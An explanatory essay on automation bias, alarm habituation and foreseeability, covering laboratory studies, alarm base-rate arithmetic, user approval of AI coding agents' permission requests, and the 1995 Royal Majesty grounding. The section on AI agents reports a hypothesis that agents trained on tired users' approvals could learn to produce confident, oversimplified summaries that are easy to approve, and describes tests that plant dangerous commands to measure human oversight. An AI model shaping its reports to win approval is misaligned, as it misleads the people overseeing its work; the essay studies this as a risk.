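# Automation bias, alarm habituation and the foreseeability of harm in safety-critical operation

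## What automation bias, alarm habituation and foreseeability mean

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or its silence, instead of checking other available information. Alarm habituation is a weaker or slower response to an alarm after repeated exposure to it. Both affect people who supervise equipment, such as pilots, ship's officers, nurses, rail controllers and drivers of partly automated cars. Much of the early research on automation bias came from aviation in the 1990s, and researchers have since found it in medicine and in work with AI systems. Foreseeability is whether a given person or organisation could reasonably have anticipated a kind of harm before it happened. Automation bias and alarm habituation complicate that question because an operator may have stopped checking after earlier checks never found a problem.

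A hypothetical night shift at a chemical plant illustrates these ideas. A computer monitors the pressure in a reactor and shows the operator one line of text, either "normal" or an instruction. An older dial on the wall has its own sensor. In her first weeks she compares the two every ten minutes, and they always agree. By winter she checks the dial once an hour, and by spring once a shift, though nobody has told her to change her routine. The room also has a gas detector with a loud horn, which goes off when a technician flushes a line or the wiring gets damp. At first she gets up as soon as it sounds. After half a year she finishes what she is doing first, and some nights she silences the horn from her chair.

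### Following the machine

The slide from checking every ten minutes to checking once a shift is drift, a gradual change in how operators or organisations use a machine without anyone deciding to change it. It is also automation complacency if the operator checks less often than the machine's failure rate and the stakes warrant. Someone who rarely checks a very dependable display may therefore be doing the right thing. To call an operator complacent, we need a standard for how often she should have checked, and after an accident it is tempting to assume that she should have checked more often than she did.

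Suppose the computer's sensor sticks. The pressure climbs and the dial moves into the red, but the screen still shows "normal" and she does not look at the dial. This is an omission error, in which she misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. On another night the screen shows an instruction to vent the reactor while the dial reads normal, and she vents it. This is a commission error, in which she acts on a wrong machine output although contrary evidence was available. Skitka's *Automation*, the final report of a research programme for NASA, attributes both errors to automation bias. Her definition of commission errors covers people who never verify the instruction and people who follow it despite contrary readings.

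*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes between weak and strong automation bias. In the weak form, the operator follows the machine without consulting evidence she could easily check. In the strong form, she knows of the contrary evidence and follows the machine anyway, perhaps deciding that an old dial that disagrees must be broken. The paper connects the weak form with negligence and describes the strong form as deference, in which the operator treats the machine as a higher authority than her other instruments.

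Under either version, an error counts as bias only if contrary evidence existed and was available. If the operator who vents the reactor had no dial to check, she has not shown bias, because she was acting on bad information. Jovchevski and colleagues also exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload. Much depends on what "available" means, since it can describe a dial three metres away or a reading that someone could have obtained with ten free minutes and a telephone.

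Researchers disagree about why automation bias occurs. One explanation is that people use the machine's output as a mental shortcut, to save the effort of gathering and comparing information. The other is that they overtrust the machine, believing it to be more capable than it is. The evidence that Jovchevski and colleagues review suggests that both explanations hold in some conditions. In early experiments by Skitka's group, where contrary information was easy to see, believing that computers are superior strongly predicted whether people followed a wrong recommendation. When information took more effort to obtain, such beliefs mattered less, and attention and effort mattered more.

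*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, found complacency when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. But Jovchevski and colleagues point to later evidence of automation bias even in people with only one task, such as interpreting a heart tracing with a computer's help.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the current summary of the evidence on AI. In it, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, though its size and persistence appear to vary by task, interface and accountability. In one randomised experiment they describe, 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, and when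 they held more favourable attitudes toward AI. Bengio and colleagues also note that outside researchers have limited access to data on real use, and that there is little long-term research on sustained interaction with AI systems. Long-term research matters because drift takes months, and an experiment that lasts an afternoon is unlikely to detect it.

### Trust, reliance and compliance

In *Trust in automation* (2004), a standard treatment of trust in machines, Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. This attitude is only one of the things that affect how an operator uses a machine. An operator who distrusts the computer may still skip the dial because three telephones are ringing, and one who trusts it completely may read the dial every ten minutes because her supervisor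 is watching. Infrequent checking is therefore weak evidence of what an operator believed.

Calibrated trust matches how reliable the machine is in the situation at hand. Lee and See call trust above that level overtrust and trust below it distrust. They link these to what Parasuraman and Riley, in a 1997 paper, called misuse (overreliance on automation) and disuse (neglecting or underusing it). Parasuraman and Riley also used the term "abuse" for designers and managers automating a function without due regard for the effect on human performance. The operator is then left with whatever the machine doesn't do, which in the chemical plant means sitting in front of a screen that shows "normal".

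The words "in the situation at hand" matter to the definition because a computer that is right on 9,999 nights in 10,000 deserves great trust on average but none on the night its sensor sticks. Lee and See use "temporal specificity" for how closely trust follows such changes from moment to moment, and "functional specificity" for how well it distinguishes one part of a machine from another. The operator's long run of agreeing readings gives her neither. Those readings are what Lee and See call performance information, a record of what the machine has done. She lacks process information, which concerns how the machine works. If she had known that a stuck sensor produces a steady "normal", she would have had a reason to glance at the dial, however many quiet nights had passed.

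Lee and See use "reliance" for any dependence on automation. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), Meyer used it more narrowly, distinguishing two responses to a warning system. Reliance is assuming all is well while the machine is silent, and compliance is acting when it raises an alarm or gives an instruction. The narrower usage is more useful for understanding accidents because the same operator can rely too much and comply too little on the same shift, for example by no longer looking at the dial and no longer responding to the horn.

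Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether false alarms reduce only compliance and misses reduce only reliance. In their experiment, 32 students tracked a moving target while monitoring a gauge, most of them with an automated alert. Frequent misses appeared to reduce only reliance. Frequent false alarms reduced both. Participants kept watching the gauge even while the alert was silent, and their tracking suffered. The students knew in advance which kind of error to expect, and a real failure occurred in half the trials, so the result may not fully apply to a control room where leaks are rare. Still, it gives designers a reason to treat false alarms as harmful to the whole job.

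### Why most alarms for a rare hazard are false

The horn in the plant gives two kinds of unneeded alarm. Damp wiring causes false alarms, which signal a condition that does not exist. Flushing a line causes nuisance alarms, in which gas does reach the trigger level but nobody needs to act. An engineer would fix false alarms with a better sensor and nuisance alarms with a better trigger rule, but either kind sends the operator down the corridor unnecessarily.

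Some of this noise is unavoidable because a detector's readings vary, and those from safe air overlap with those from a small leak. The designer has to set the trigger level within that overlap. A low level catches nearly every leak but often sounds the alarm in safe air. Raising it reduces false alarms but misses more leaks. The likelihood that an alarm signals a real leak also depends on the base rate, which is how often the hazard is present.

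Let p be the share of checks on which a hazard is present, s the share of hazards that the detector catches, and f the share of safe checks on which it sounds anyway. The probability that an alarm is true is then:

P(hazard | alarm) = (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

The top line counts true alarms, and the bottom line counts all alarms, true and false. Take a hazard present in 1 of every 1,000 checks, and a detector that catches 99% of hazards and sounds on 5% of safe checks. Over 100,000 checks the expected result is this:

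| | Alarm | Silence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard present | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| No hazard | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,094 | 94,906 | 100,000 |

Of 5,094 alarms, 99 (1.9%) are true. The detector is good, but most of its alarms are false because safe checks outnumber dangerous ones by 999 to 1. Even a small error rate on the safe checks therefore produces far more false alarms than there are dangerous checks to detect.

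Making the detector more sensitive hardly helps. Even if it caught every hazard, under 2% of alarms would be true. Raising the trigger level helps a little, but the detector then misses more hazards. If it caught 90% of hazards and sounded on 1% of safe checks, about 8% of alarms would be true, but it would miss nine more hazards in every hundred. To make even half the alarms true while still catching 99% of hazards, the designer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.1%, roughly the base rate of the hazard. In general, a sensitive alarm for a rare event will be mostly false unless it sounds on safe checks about as rarely as the event occurs, and few detectors distinguish hazards from safe conditions that well.

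As the column for silence shows, the chance of a hazard falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 95,000 when the horn is quiet. The operator therefore has excellent grounds for relaxing when the horn is silent but poor grounds for believing it when it sounds. These odds encourage high reliance and low compliance even in an operator with no character flaw.

Parasuraman and Riley identified false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and attributed many of them to a failure to consider the base rate when setting the trade-off between false alarms and misses. Anyone with reasonable estimates of the base rate (p), the alarm's sensitivity (s) and its false-alarm rate (f) can calculate, before installing the alarm, roughly what share of its alerts will be false.

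### Habituation and the cry-wolf effect

The operator's slower walk to the detector has two possible explanations, and they call for different remedies.

People and animals habituate when they respond less and less to a repeated stimulus that is followed by nothing of consequence. The response tends to return after a rest or when the stimulus changes. Habituation doesn't depend on what an operator thinks of an alarm, so she could habituate to a horn she believes is perfectly accurate if it sounded often enough and required little action from her. She may not notice that she is responding less.

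The cry-wolf effect occurs when earlier false alarms make an operator less likely to respond to true ones, or slower to do so. The operator has learned that the alarm is usually false and acts on that belief. A new sound might restore a habituated response for a while, but it would do little for an operator who has concluded that 98% of alarms are false, because it would not make the alarms more accurate.

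Discounting alarms in this way can be rational. If only about one alarm in fifty-one is true, answering every alarm makes sense only when the harm averted outweighs the burden of about fifty-one trips. It may well not for a blocked filter, but it plainly does for an explosive gas leak, and an operator who ignores that alarm is making a mistake even though she has the odds right. She might also check a second gauge before responding, or recall that a technician is flushing the line tonight, and so sort the alarms better than any rule that treats them all alike. How well she can do this depends largely on whether the plant has given her a second gauge.

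People do not adjust perfectly to the validity of warnings. In the experiment reported in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, students with a warning indicator partly adapted to how valid its warnings were, but kept responding to worthless warnings to the end. They complied too much, which is the opposite of the cry-wolf effect. A log showing that responses to an alarm have slowed from ten seconds to ninety is not enough to distinguish habituation from discounting, or either from a staff shortage.

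### Three meanings of foreseeability

"Could anyone have seen this coming?" runs together three questions with different answers.

One question of foreseeability is whether the operator could have anticipated the harm at the time, given what she knew, what was in front of her and how much time she had. A steady "normal" reading and a year of agreement between screen and dial are both reasons to think she could not.

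Foreseeability also concerns the organisation that runs the machine or the company that makes it. Both can see patterns in alarm counts, response times, complaints, near misses and test results across hundreds of shifts and sites. The maker may know even more. Bengio and colleagues observe that AI developers know what safety problems arose during development and how their models performed in internal evaluations, and that much of this stays undisclosed. Makers should also sometimes expect users to misuse a product. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) quotes the US road-safety regulator on at least 13 fatal crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance system Autopilot, in which "foreseeable driver misuse" played an apparent role. The phrase attributes the misuse to the driver, and it also raises the question of what the manufacturer could anticipate.

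A court decides whether harm was foreseeable by asking what a reasonable person in the defendant's position should have anticipated. The standard does not depend on what the defendant actually anticipated, so a defendant can fail it without having suspected anything. The legal tests differ between fields of law.

Drift may make harm less foreseeable to the operator while making it more foreseeable to people elsewhere in the organisation. Each uneventful night gives the operator another reason not to check the dial and makes a failure harder for her to imagine. Over the same nights, the plant accumulates records of sparser dial readings and slower responses to the horn.

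There are reasons to doubt that it works so neatly. Records help only if somebody keeps and reads them, and managers can become less vigilant too, reassured by a long log without an accident just as the operator is reassured by her screen. Managers may also know that operators in general stop checking without knowing that this sensor will stick, and people disagree about how specific foresight must be. The operator, too, may have been unable to foresee the failure on the night it happened, yet well able to notice, back in the winter, that she had stopped looking at the dial. Researchers can use accident records to test the idea if the records show what information existed before the harm, who held it, and whether the operator had any way to get it.

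## Laboratory studies of how people stop checking a reliable machine

Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, predicted automation complacency in *Ironies of Automation*, about ten years before anyone demonstrated it in an experiment. She considered chemical plants and flight decks where engineers have automated as much as they can. The operator is left with the tasks they could not automate, which in practice means watching the automation and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that people are bad at this kind of watching, and that automation erodes the skills they need to take over.

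Earlier vigilance studies had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor for problems, and somebody has to notice when the alarm itself stops working. Bainbridge did not expect operators to notice this after the equipment had worked acceptably for a long time. The classic solution was to make operators log the readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

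Engineers install a computer because it makes decisions faster than a person and takes more variables into account, so nobody can follow its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, sometimes in tasks that engineers gave to a computer because human judgement was not good enough.

The physical and mental skills needed to take over fade without practice. Operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who suddenly has to take over from a computer has not had that preparation.

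### Steady automation and missed failures

Bainbridge was reasoning from vigilance research and knowledge of process plants. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) supplied the first experimental evidence. Its 40 participants ran a flight simulation on a personal computer over four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, either high or low, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for the others.

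After about 20 minutes the two groups had diverged. People whose automation had constant reliability caught about a third of its failures, compared with about four-fifths for people whose automation varied in reliability. But when monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and varying the reliability made no difference.

Boredom alone explains that last result poorly, because participants who had lost vigilance through boredom should have done worst when they had nothing else to do. Malfunctions were also far more frequent than in a real cockpit, so the display was never as uneventful as the ones Bainbridge had in mind. The experiment supports a narrower claim, that people neglect a steady automated task when other work competes for their attention.

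### Performance with and without an aid

Everyone in the 1993 experiments had automation, so the experiments could not show whether people would have missed the same problems without it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) made that comparison in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, with 80 student volunteers in a basic flight simulator. According to Aviation Today (2000), half flew with an automated aid and half relied on the flight instruments alone. The instruments were always correct and in view, while the aid was very reliable but on a few occasions failed to announce an event or gave a wrong instruction.

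When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded about 59% of the time, while students without it responded to about 97% of the same events. When the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time. The unaided group received no instructions, so it has no equivalent rate.

These errors meet the strict definition of automation bias, because correct evidence was on the screen throughout. Skitka concluded from the matched events that the aid itself produced the omission errors, since general carelessness would have shown up in both groups. In the same comparison, the aid modestly improved performance on the events it handled correctly. An average over all events could therefore make the aid look worth buying while hiding how badly its users do when it fails to prompt them. The participants were students using a simple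 simulator, though, with no lives at stake and little experience with the instruments.

### Which of a machine's errors does more damage

The students' aid failed both by staying silent and by giving wrong instructions. Other experiments separated the two kinds of error to test an idea drawn from Meyer's work: that misses reduce only reliance and false alarms reduce only compliance.

Dixon and Wickens found early hints that frequent false alarms reduce both reliance and compliance. In their simulation, pilots flew a drone while an audible alert monitored four gauges. The measures were not sensitive enough to settle whether false alarms affected both. A follow-up experiment tracked eye movements and found that frequent false alarms drew people's gaze toward the gauges and away from their other tasks.

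In the 2006 experiment with students tracking a target beside a gauge, Dixon and colleagues made the aids err far more often. The two imperfect aids were each wrong on 32 of 80 trials. One aid's errors were all false alarms, and the other's were all missed failures. The researchers scored detection using d′ ("d-prime"), which measures how well someone distinguishes real failures from normal readings, regardless of how readily they press the button. Students with no aid scored 3.03. Those whose aid missed failures scored 2.61, which was not reliably different from having no aid. Those whose aid gave false alarms scored 2.04, which was worse than having no aid.

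The cry-wolf effect was small. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid still responded to 93% of its true alarms, perhaps because 40 of its 72 alarms were true, a much higher proportion than is usual for alarms for rare hazards. Students with the other aid overlooked only 5% of the failures it missed, far below the omission rate in the flight simulator. That aid missed four of every five failures, so students had no reason to stop checking for themselves.

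It is less clear why students with the false-alarm-prone aid kept watching the gauge while the aid was silent, since that aid never missed a failure. False alarms may have damaged their trust in the aid as a whole. The students may also have been preparing for an alarm, since the aid sounded on nine trials in ten. The gauge's safe range changed every trial, so looking early could help them judge the alarm faster.

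### When an unnoticed failure counts as a success

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review proposes an explanation for most of these results. Attention is limited, and people tend to direct it where it has recently been useful. Operators therefore look less often at a channel that never shows trouble, especially when another task is demanding, and so have fewer chances to see the machine fail. Only a failure they notice gives them a reason to look more often. If they miss a failure because they are looking elsewhere, and it does no immediate harm, they experience it as another success, which gives them one more reason not to look.

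Some people look at a reading that contradicts the machine and follow the machine anyway, apparently without taking the reading in. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found a related error among airline pilots who flew simulated scenarios in which the automation sometimes failed. When the pilots later described their decisions, they were likely to "remember" confirming cues that had never been there.

A simple model shows how quickly such a loop could work. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from any experiment. Let trust, T, run from 0 to 1 and start at 0.5. After each apparent success it closes 5% of the remaining gap to 1, so that after n successes in a row:

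T = 1 − 0.5 × 0.95ⁿ

Let the chance that the operator checks the machine be 1 − T.

| Apparent successes in a row | Trust | Chance of checking next time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.70 | 30% |
| 20 | 0.82 | 18% |
| 50 | 0.96 | 4% |
| 100 | 0.997 | 0.3% |

After 50 apparent successes, the operator catches the next failure about 4% of the time. Otherwise, she counts it as another success, and her trust rises again.

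Much of this decline occurs because the rule counts successes that nobody verified. If trust rose only when the operator checked and found the machine correct, it would grow more slowly as she checked less, and after 50 uses she would still be checking about 22% of the time. Under the original rule, if the machine failed on every use after the fiftieth without visible harm, there is about a 46% chance that she would never notice.

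Real operators are unlikely to behave as simply as the model does. In the model, checking can fall toward zero, whereas many people still glance at a dial out of habit, and harm from a failure usually becomes visible eventually. The model does show that a person can almost stop noticing a machine's failures through many small adjustments, each of which seems reasonable at the time.

### How much checking is enough

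The model does not show that checking 4% of the time is too little. Moray and Inagaki (2000), in *Attention and Complacency*, raised this objection against the research as a whole. An operator with several displays has to divide her attention among them, and she does best to look only occasionally at a display that rarely shows trouble. Suppose a check takes ten seconds and a missed failure causes an hour of rework. Checking every output then saves time only if the machine fails more than once in 360 uses. Even someone who looks as often as she should will miss failures that occur between glances. Moray and Inagaki concluded that missed failures alone cannot establish complacency. Researchers have to measure how often people look and compare that with how often an optimal monitor would have looked.

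In the 1993 experiments, people whose automation varied in reliability caught more than twice as many failures as people whose automation had constant reliability. Both groups had the same displays and competing tasks, so the constant-reliability group was not at the limit of what a person could do. But the other group also had more reason to look, since their automation kept changing, and an optimal monitor might have treated the two situations differently too. This objection is weaker for participants whose automation stayed at the low level of reliability, because steadily poor automation deserves frequent checks.

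In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 participants supervise a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. Participants could call up readings to verify each diagnosis, and the researchers recorded how much of the relevant information they sampled. Participants generally checked too little to verify the aid's advice. When the aid eventually gave a wrong diagnosis, the people who followed it tended to be those who had checked least, though some who had checked little did not follow it.

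This is better evidence of complacency than a count of missed failures. But complete verification of a diagnosis is a demanding standard. If the aid is nearly always right and each check takes time, even an optimal monitor might skip some checks.

### Tests of remedies

Bahner and colleagues also tested a remedy. During training, some participants saw the aid make a few wrong diagnoses, while the rest were only told that it could make mistakes. Those who had seen it fail checked its diagnoses significantly more afterwards. If the 2010 account is correct, this effect should fade over months of correct diagnoses, but a single laboratory study cannot show how quickly. Bainbridge had advised against a more drastic version, in which managers make the computer fail more often during real work to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting it.

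She suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tried something similar in 1996 with the same kind of flight simulation. They gave the automated task back to participants for ten minutes in the middle of the experiment, then automated it again. Participants detected significantly more failures afterwards. Here too the benefit lasted at least for the rest of the session, but nobody tracked it over months.

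Verbal warnings are less effective. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick trained people about automation bias and the errors it causes, which reduced commission errors but not omission errors. This may be because a wrong instruction gives people an occasion to remember their training, whereas omission errors happen when nothing prompts them. The 2010 review went further, stating that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to make either error, so adding a second person does not help much if both rely on the same machine.

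Experiments on accountability have had mixed results. Mosier and colleagues found that telling airline pilots they would have to answer for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. But that finding came from an analysis after the experiment, and conscientious pilots may be more inclined both to feel accountable and to check. In a 2000 experiment with students, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that making participants accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions reduced both kinds of error. The results may differ because professional pilots already feel as accountable as an experimenter could make them.

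Another remedy is to have people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this along with two other designs that slow people down, such as making them wait for the AI's suggestion. Together, the three designs reduced overreliance more than explaining the AI's suggestion did, but participants liked them less, and they mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend having people answer first, partly because it leaves a record of what they thought before seeing the machine's answer. This requires a question the person can answer unaided, so it suits reading a medical scan better than monitoring a screen that shows "normal" all night.

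### Approving the actions of AI agents

Most of these experiments lasted an afternoon or less. Researchers have also observed drivers over weeks and physicians working with diagnostic AI, and the use of AI agents now produces far more records of supervision than any laboratory could. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps, for example by editing files and running commands on a programmer's computer. Because some commands are destructive, an agent may stop and ask its user for permission. The user is then in much the same position as Bainbridge's operator, supervising work that often goes faster than she can follow.

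Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) includes data on its programming agent, Claude Code, which at the time asked users by default to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used fully automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions (a turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping).

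Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. If so, experienced users have replaced one kind of checking with another that may suit the task better, and Moray and Inagaki would have no grounds for calling them complacent. The rise in interruptions is evidence that people don't simply stop paying attention.

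But an interruption does not always mean that someone caught an error. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions that Anthropic classified, users most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). Another 17% interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because they already had enough help to continue alone. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more input. Some of the growth in automatic approval may come from users adjusting a default setting they never liked, and people who reach 750 sessions presumably kept using the agent because they found it trustworthy enough. As Anthropic notes, software is unusually easy to test before release, so the pattern may not carry over to other work.

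Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes a more direct test. It reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests, but most requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness. The company therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

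Habituation could produce this decline, but so could testers learning that the requests were nearly always safe. The decline resembles the toy model's figure after 50 successes only by coincidence, since the model starts at 50%. The starting point is arguably more important. About 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session, so fatigue during the session can explain only a small part of the problem. Testers may have brought the habit of approving from their everyday work, failed to recognise the danger, or cared less because the code was not their own. Anthropic published the study to support replacing human approval with an automated check, so it had an interest in finding that human approval works badly.

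People do seem to think harder when the agent asks them to approve a plan than when it asks for permission. Users reject 39% of plans, though many of those rejections probably have nothing to do with danger, since users may simply have opinions about how to do the work. A permission request is more like a nuisance alarm, because users seldom need to do anything except click.

Mitchell and colleagues expect oversight to get worse with use. They argue in a position paper that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who delegate a task to an agent lose the skill and situational awareness they need to judge its work. They reject the reply that users will adapt as they did to search engines, because an agent's user has to authorise actions in a long plan already under way rather than evaluate a set of results. Much of their evidence comes from older automation, studies of chatbots and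 users' own accounts. However, experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent more often, which suggests that some adaptation does occur.

Mitchell and colleagues' most original argument is that user fatigue could affect how agents are trained. Developers commonly use human feedback to train the models behind agents, and they may treat approval as a sign that the agent did well. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to approve. Users would mistake an unnoticed failure for a success, and the training data would record it as one. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and do not measure it.

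Mitchell and colleagues also propose planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the user catches them, much as Anthropic did with its testers. A user who misses one could be given a break or retraining. Bainbridge's warning about artificial failures applies here, since users might come to distrust the agent or treat every oddity as a test. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance. But it would let an employer estimate, before any accident, how often its staff approve a dangerous command.

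## A ship that lost its satellite position: the Royal Majesty, 1995

On the night of 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, with 1,509 people aboard, ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket, Massachusetts (miles here are nautical miles, about 1.85 km each). Its officers thought they were 17 miles away, in a deep-water shipping lane. Nobody was hurt, and the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The officers made an omission error like those in the flight simulators, but theirs lasted a day and a half, while a second position receiver on the ship was working. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the voyage from testimony and the ship's records, and most of what follows comes from its report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

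### How the position failed

The ship left St George's, Bermuda, at noon on 9 June for Boston, a voyage of about 41 hours. It carried a GPS receiver, which calculates position from satellite signals, and a Loran-C receiver, which uses radio stations on land. The navigator tested both before departure. At about 12:30 he compared their positions, which agreed to within about a mile.

At 12:52 the GPS receiver lost the satellite signal because its antenna cable had partly separated from the connector. The signal returned briefly at 13:09 but was permanently lost by 13:12. The cable ran unprotected across the roof of the bridge, where people occasionally walked, and someone had painted over it at least twice. The NTSB could not determine what had pulled it loose.

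Without satellites, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position by taking the last known point and adding the distance and direction travelled since, according to the speed log and gyrocompass. This estimate leaves out the sideways push of wind and current. The wind was blowing from the east-northeast at about 16 knots, enough by the NTSB's estimate to create a current that would carry the ship 8 miles in 24 hours. It also pushed directly on the ship's tall sides. Over the 33 hours until the grounding the error grew to 17 miles, an average of only half a knot. (The NTSB puts the undetected error at more than 34 hours, which fits a count from departure.)

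The receiver signalled the change with a one-second series of chirps that sounded like a wristwatch alarm. It then showed "SOL" (no valid satellite solution) and "DR" (dead reckoning) in very small letters. The receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch normally sat. It had a switch for an external alarm, but the installer had not connected one.

The autopilot took its position from this receiver and steered to keep that position on the planned route. Raytheon, which made the receiver, had programmed it to mark dead-reckoned data as invalid. But the data still carried a GPS label, because the industry's message standard had no code for a dead-reckoning mode. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, assumed that a failed GPS unit would send blank fields, stop transmitting or repeat the same position, and did not program the autopilot to read the validity mark.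 The autopilot therefore kept the estimated position on the route while the ship itself drifted west-southwest.

The autopilot had a loud alarm for bad position data. The autopilot calculated its own position by dead reckoning, and the alarm sounded if this differed from the receiver's position by more than 200 metres. Once the receiver was also dead reckoning, from the same gyrocompass and speed log, the two positions matched. Neither accounted for the ship's drift, so the alarm would have stayed silent however far off course the ship went.

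### What the officers saw

All the watch officers testified that they knew what SOL and DR meant but had not seen the letters on this voyage, although they read coordinates off the same small screen. They had seen them many times before, during short episodes of poor reception that they called "chopping". The NTSB suggests that the officers may have learned to pay little attention to the letters, which would be alarm habituation to a visual warning.

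Chopping may also have misled the crew about what a GPS failure looks like. During chopping, the map on the radar screen jumped about and the autopilot's position alarm usually went off. This time the map was steady and the alarm was silent. The crew had been relying on the backup alarm and no longer looked at the receiver's own status display. The NTSB calls this "primary/backup inversion", a term it takes from the researchers Wiener and Curry.

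If the drift was steady, the GPS and Loran-C positions would have differed by more than the normal one mile after about two hours. Comparing them once near the end of each four-hour watch would then probably have revealed the error on the first evening, even allowing for Loran-C's lower accuracy near Bermuda. Moray and Inagaki's objection that a person can check sensibly and still miss a failure is weak when the check takes so little effort and the failure lasts so long.

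The second officer said he did not use Loran-C to verify the GPS because he considered it a backup in case the GPS failed. That policy works only if something else reveals the failure. The chief officer testified that he compared the two at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day, and that Loran-C placed the ship about a mile southeast of the GPS position. This is hard to accept, because by then Loran-C should have placed the ship around 14 miles to the west. After the grounding the Loran-C gave the correct position, and the NTSB concluded that nobody had been deliberately cross-checking. The chief officer may have misread the instrument, or remembered a check he never made, as some of the airline pilots in Mosier's simulator remembered cues that had never appeared.

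At about 18:45 the chief officer was expecting the BA buoy, which marks the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. A radar target appeared at about the time, bearing and distance he had predicted. It was probably another buoy, AR, which marks a wreck 15 miles from BA. The ship had drifted to nearly the same position relative to AR as it should have had relative to BA. Glare from the setting sun prevented him from identifying the buoy by eye, and he later explained that he had thought confirmation unnecessary because of the GPS and the radar map. When the master telephoned to ask about the buoy, for the third time since 16:45, the chief officer said the ship had passed it. He did not mention that he had seen it only on radar, and the master did not ask.

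The second officer took over at 20:00. His lookouts reported a yellow light at about 20:30, and then several high red lights to port. The red lights were on radio towers on Nantucket that are generally too far from the traffic lanes for ships there to see. He acknowledged the reports but did nothing else. At 20:42 a fishing boat tried to call the "cruise boat" by radio, and its crew agreed in Portuguese with another boat's crew that the ship was in the wrong place. The NTSB thought it reasonable that he did not respond, since the English calls conveyed no urgency and gave a position some 17 miles from where he believed he was.

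The second officer never saw the next buoy, BB, but twice told the master that he had. He later testified that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that perhaps the radar had not reflected the buoy. Shortly after 22:10 a lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead, and the ship sailed through it. At about 22:20 the ship swerved and heeled. The master ran to the bridge, switched on the second radar at a 12-mile range and saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away. The second officer had been using a 6-mile range. The master ordered a hard turn to starboard, but the ship ran aground before the helmsman could respond.

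The depth sounder also had an alarm. The officers said they normally set it to sound with less than 3 metres of water under the keel, but investigators found it set to 0, the setting for use in port, after the accident. At 3 metres it would have gone off several times, perhaps as early as 40 minutes before the grounding. The second officer could also have pressed a button to see the depth on his console.

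The difference between the two officers' errors matters for judging them. The chief officer accepted a plausible target without seeking further evidence, which is the weak form of automation bias. The second officer knew that a buoy was missing and trusted the display anyway, which looks like the strong form. His false report also deprived the master of a reason to investigate.

### Why repeated plotting confirmed nothing

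The master required the officers to plot the ship's position on the paper chart every hour. They took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, which also supplied the map on the radar screen, so the plots agreed with the map and could not serve as an independent check on the electronics. On one of his visits that evening, the master looked at the chart and the map, saw that the ship was within 200 metres of its route, and left reassured.

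Bayes' rule shows how little he had learned. A new plot changes the odds that the GPS has failed as follows:

odds after = odds before × P(plot on route | GPS failed) / P(plot on route | GPS working)

The autopilot keeps the reported position on the route, so a plot falls on the route almost every time, whether or not the GPS has failed. The probability of such a plot is close to 1 in both cases, so the ratio of the two probabilities is about 1, and even thirty plots barely change the odds that the GPS has failed. A comparison with Loran-C can reveal the failure, because the two receivers are very unlikely to agree after 14 miles of drift.

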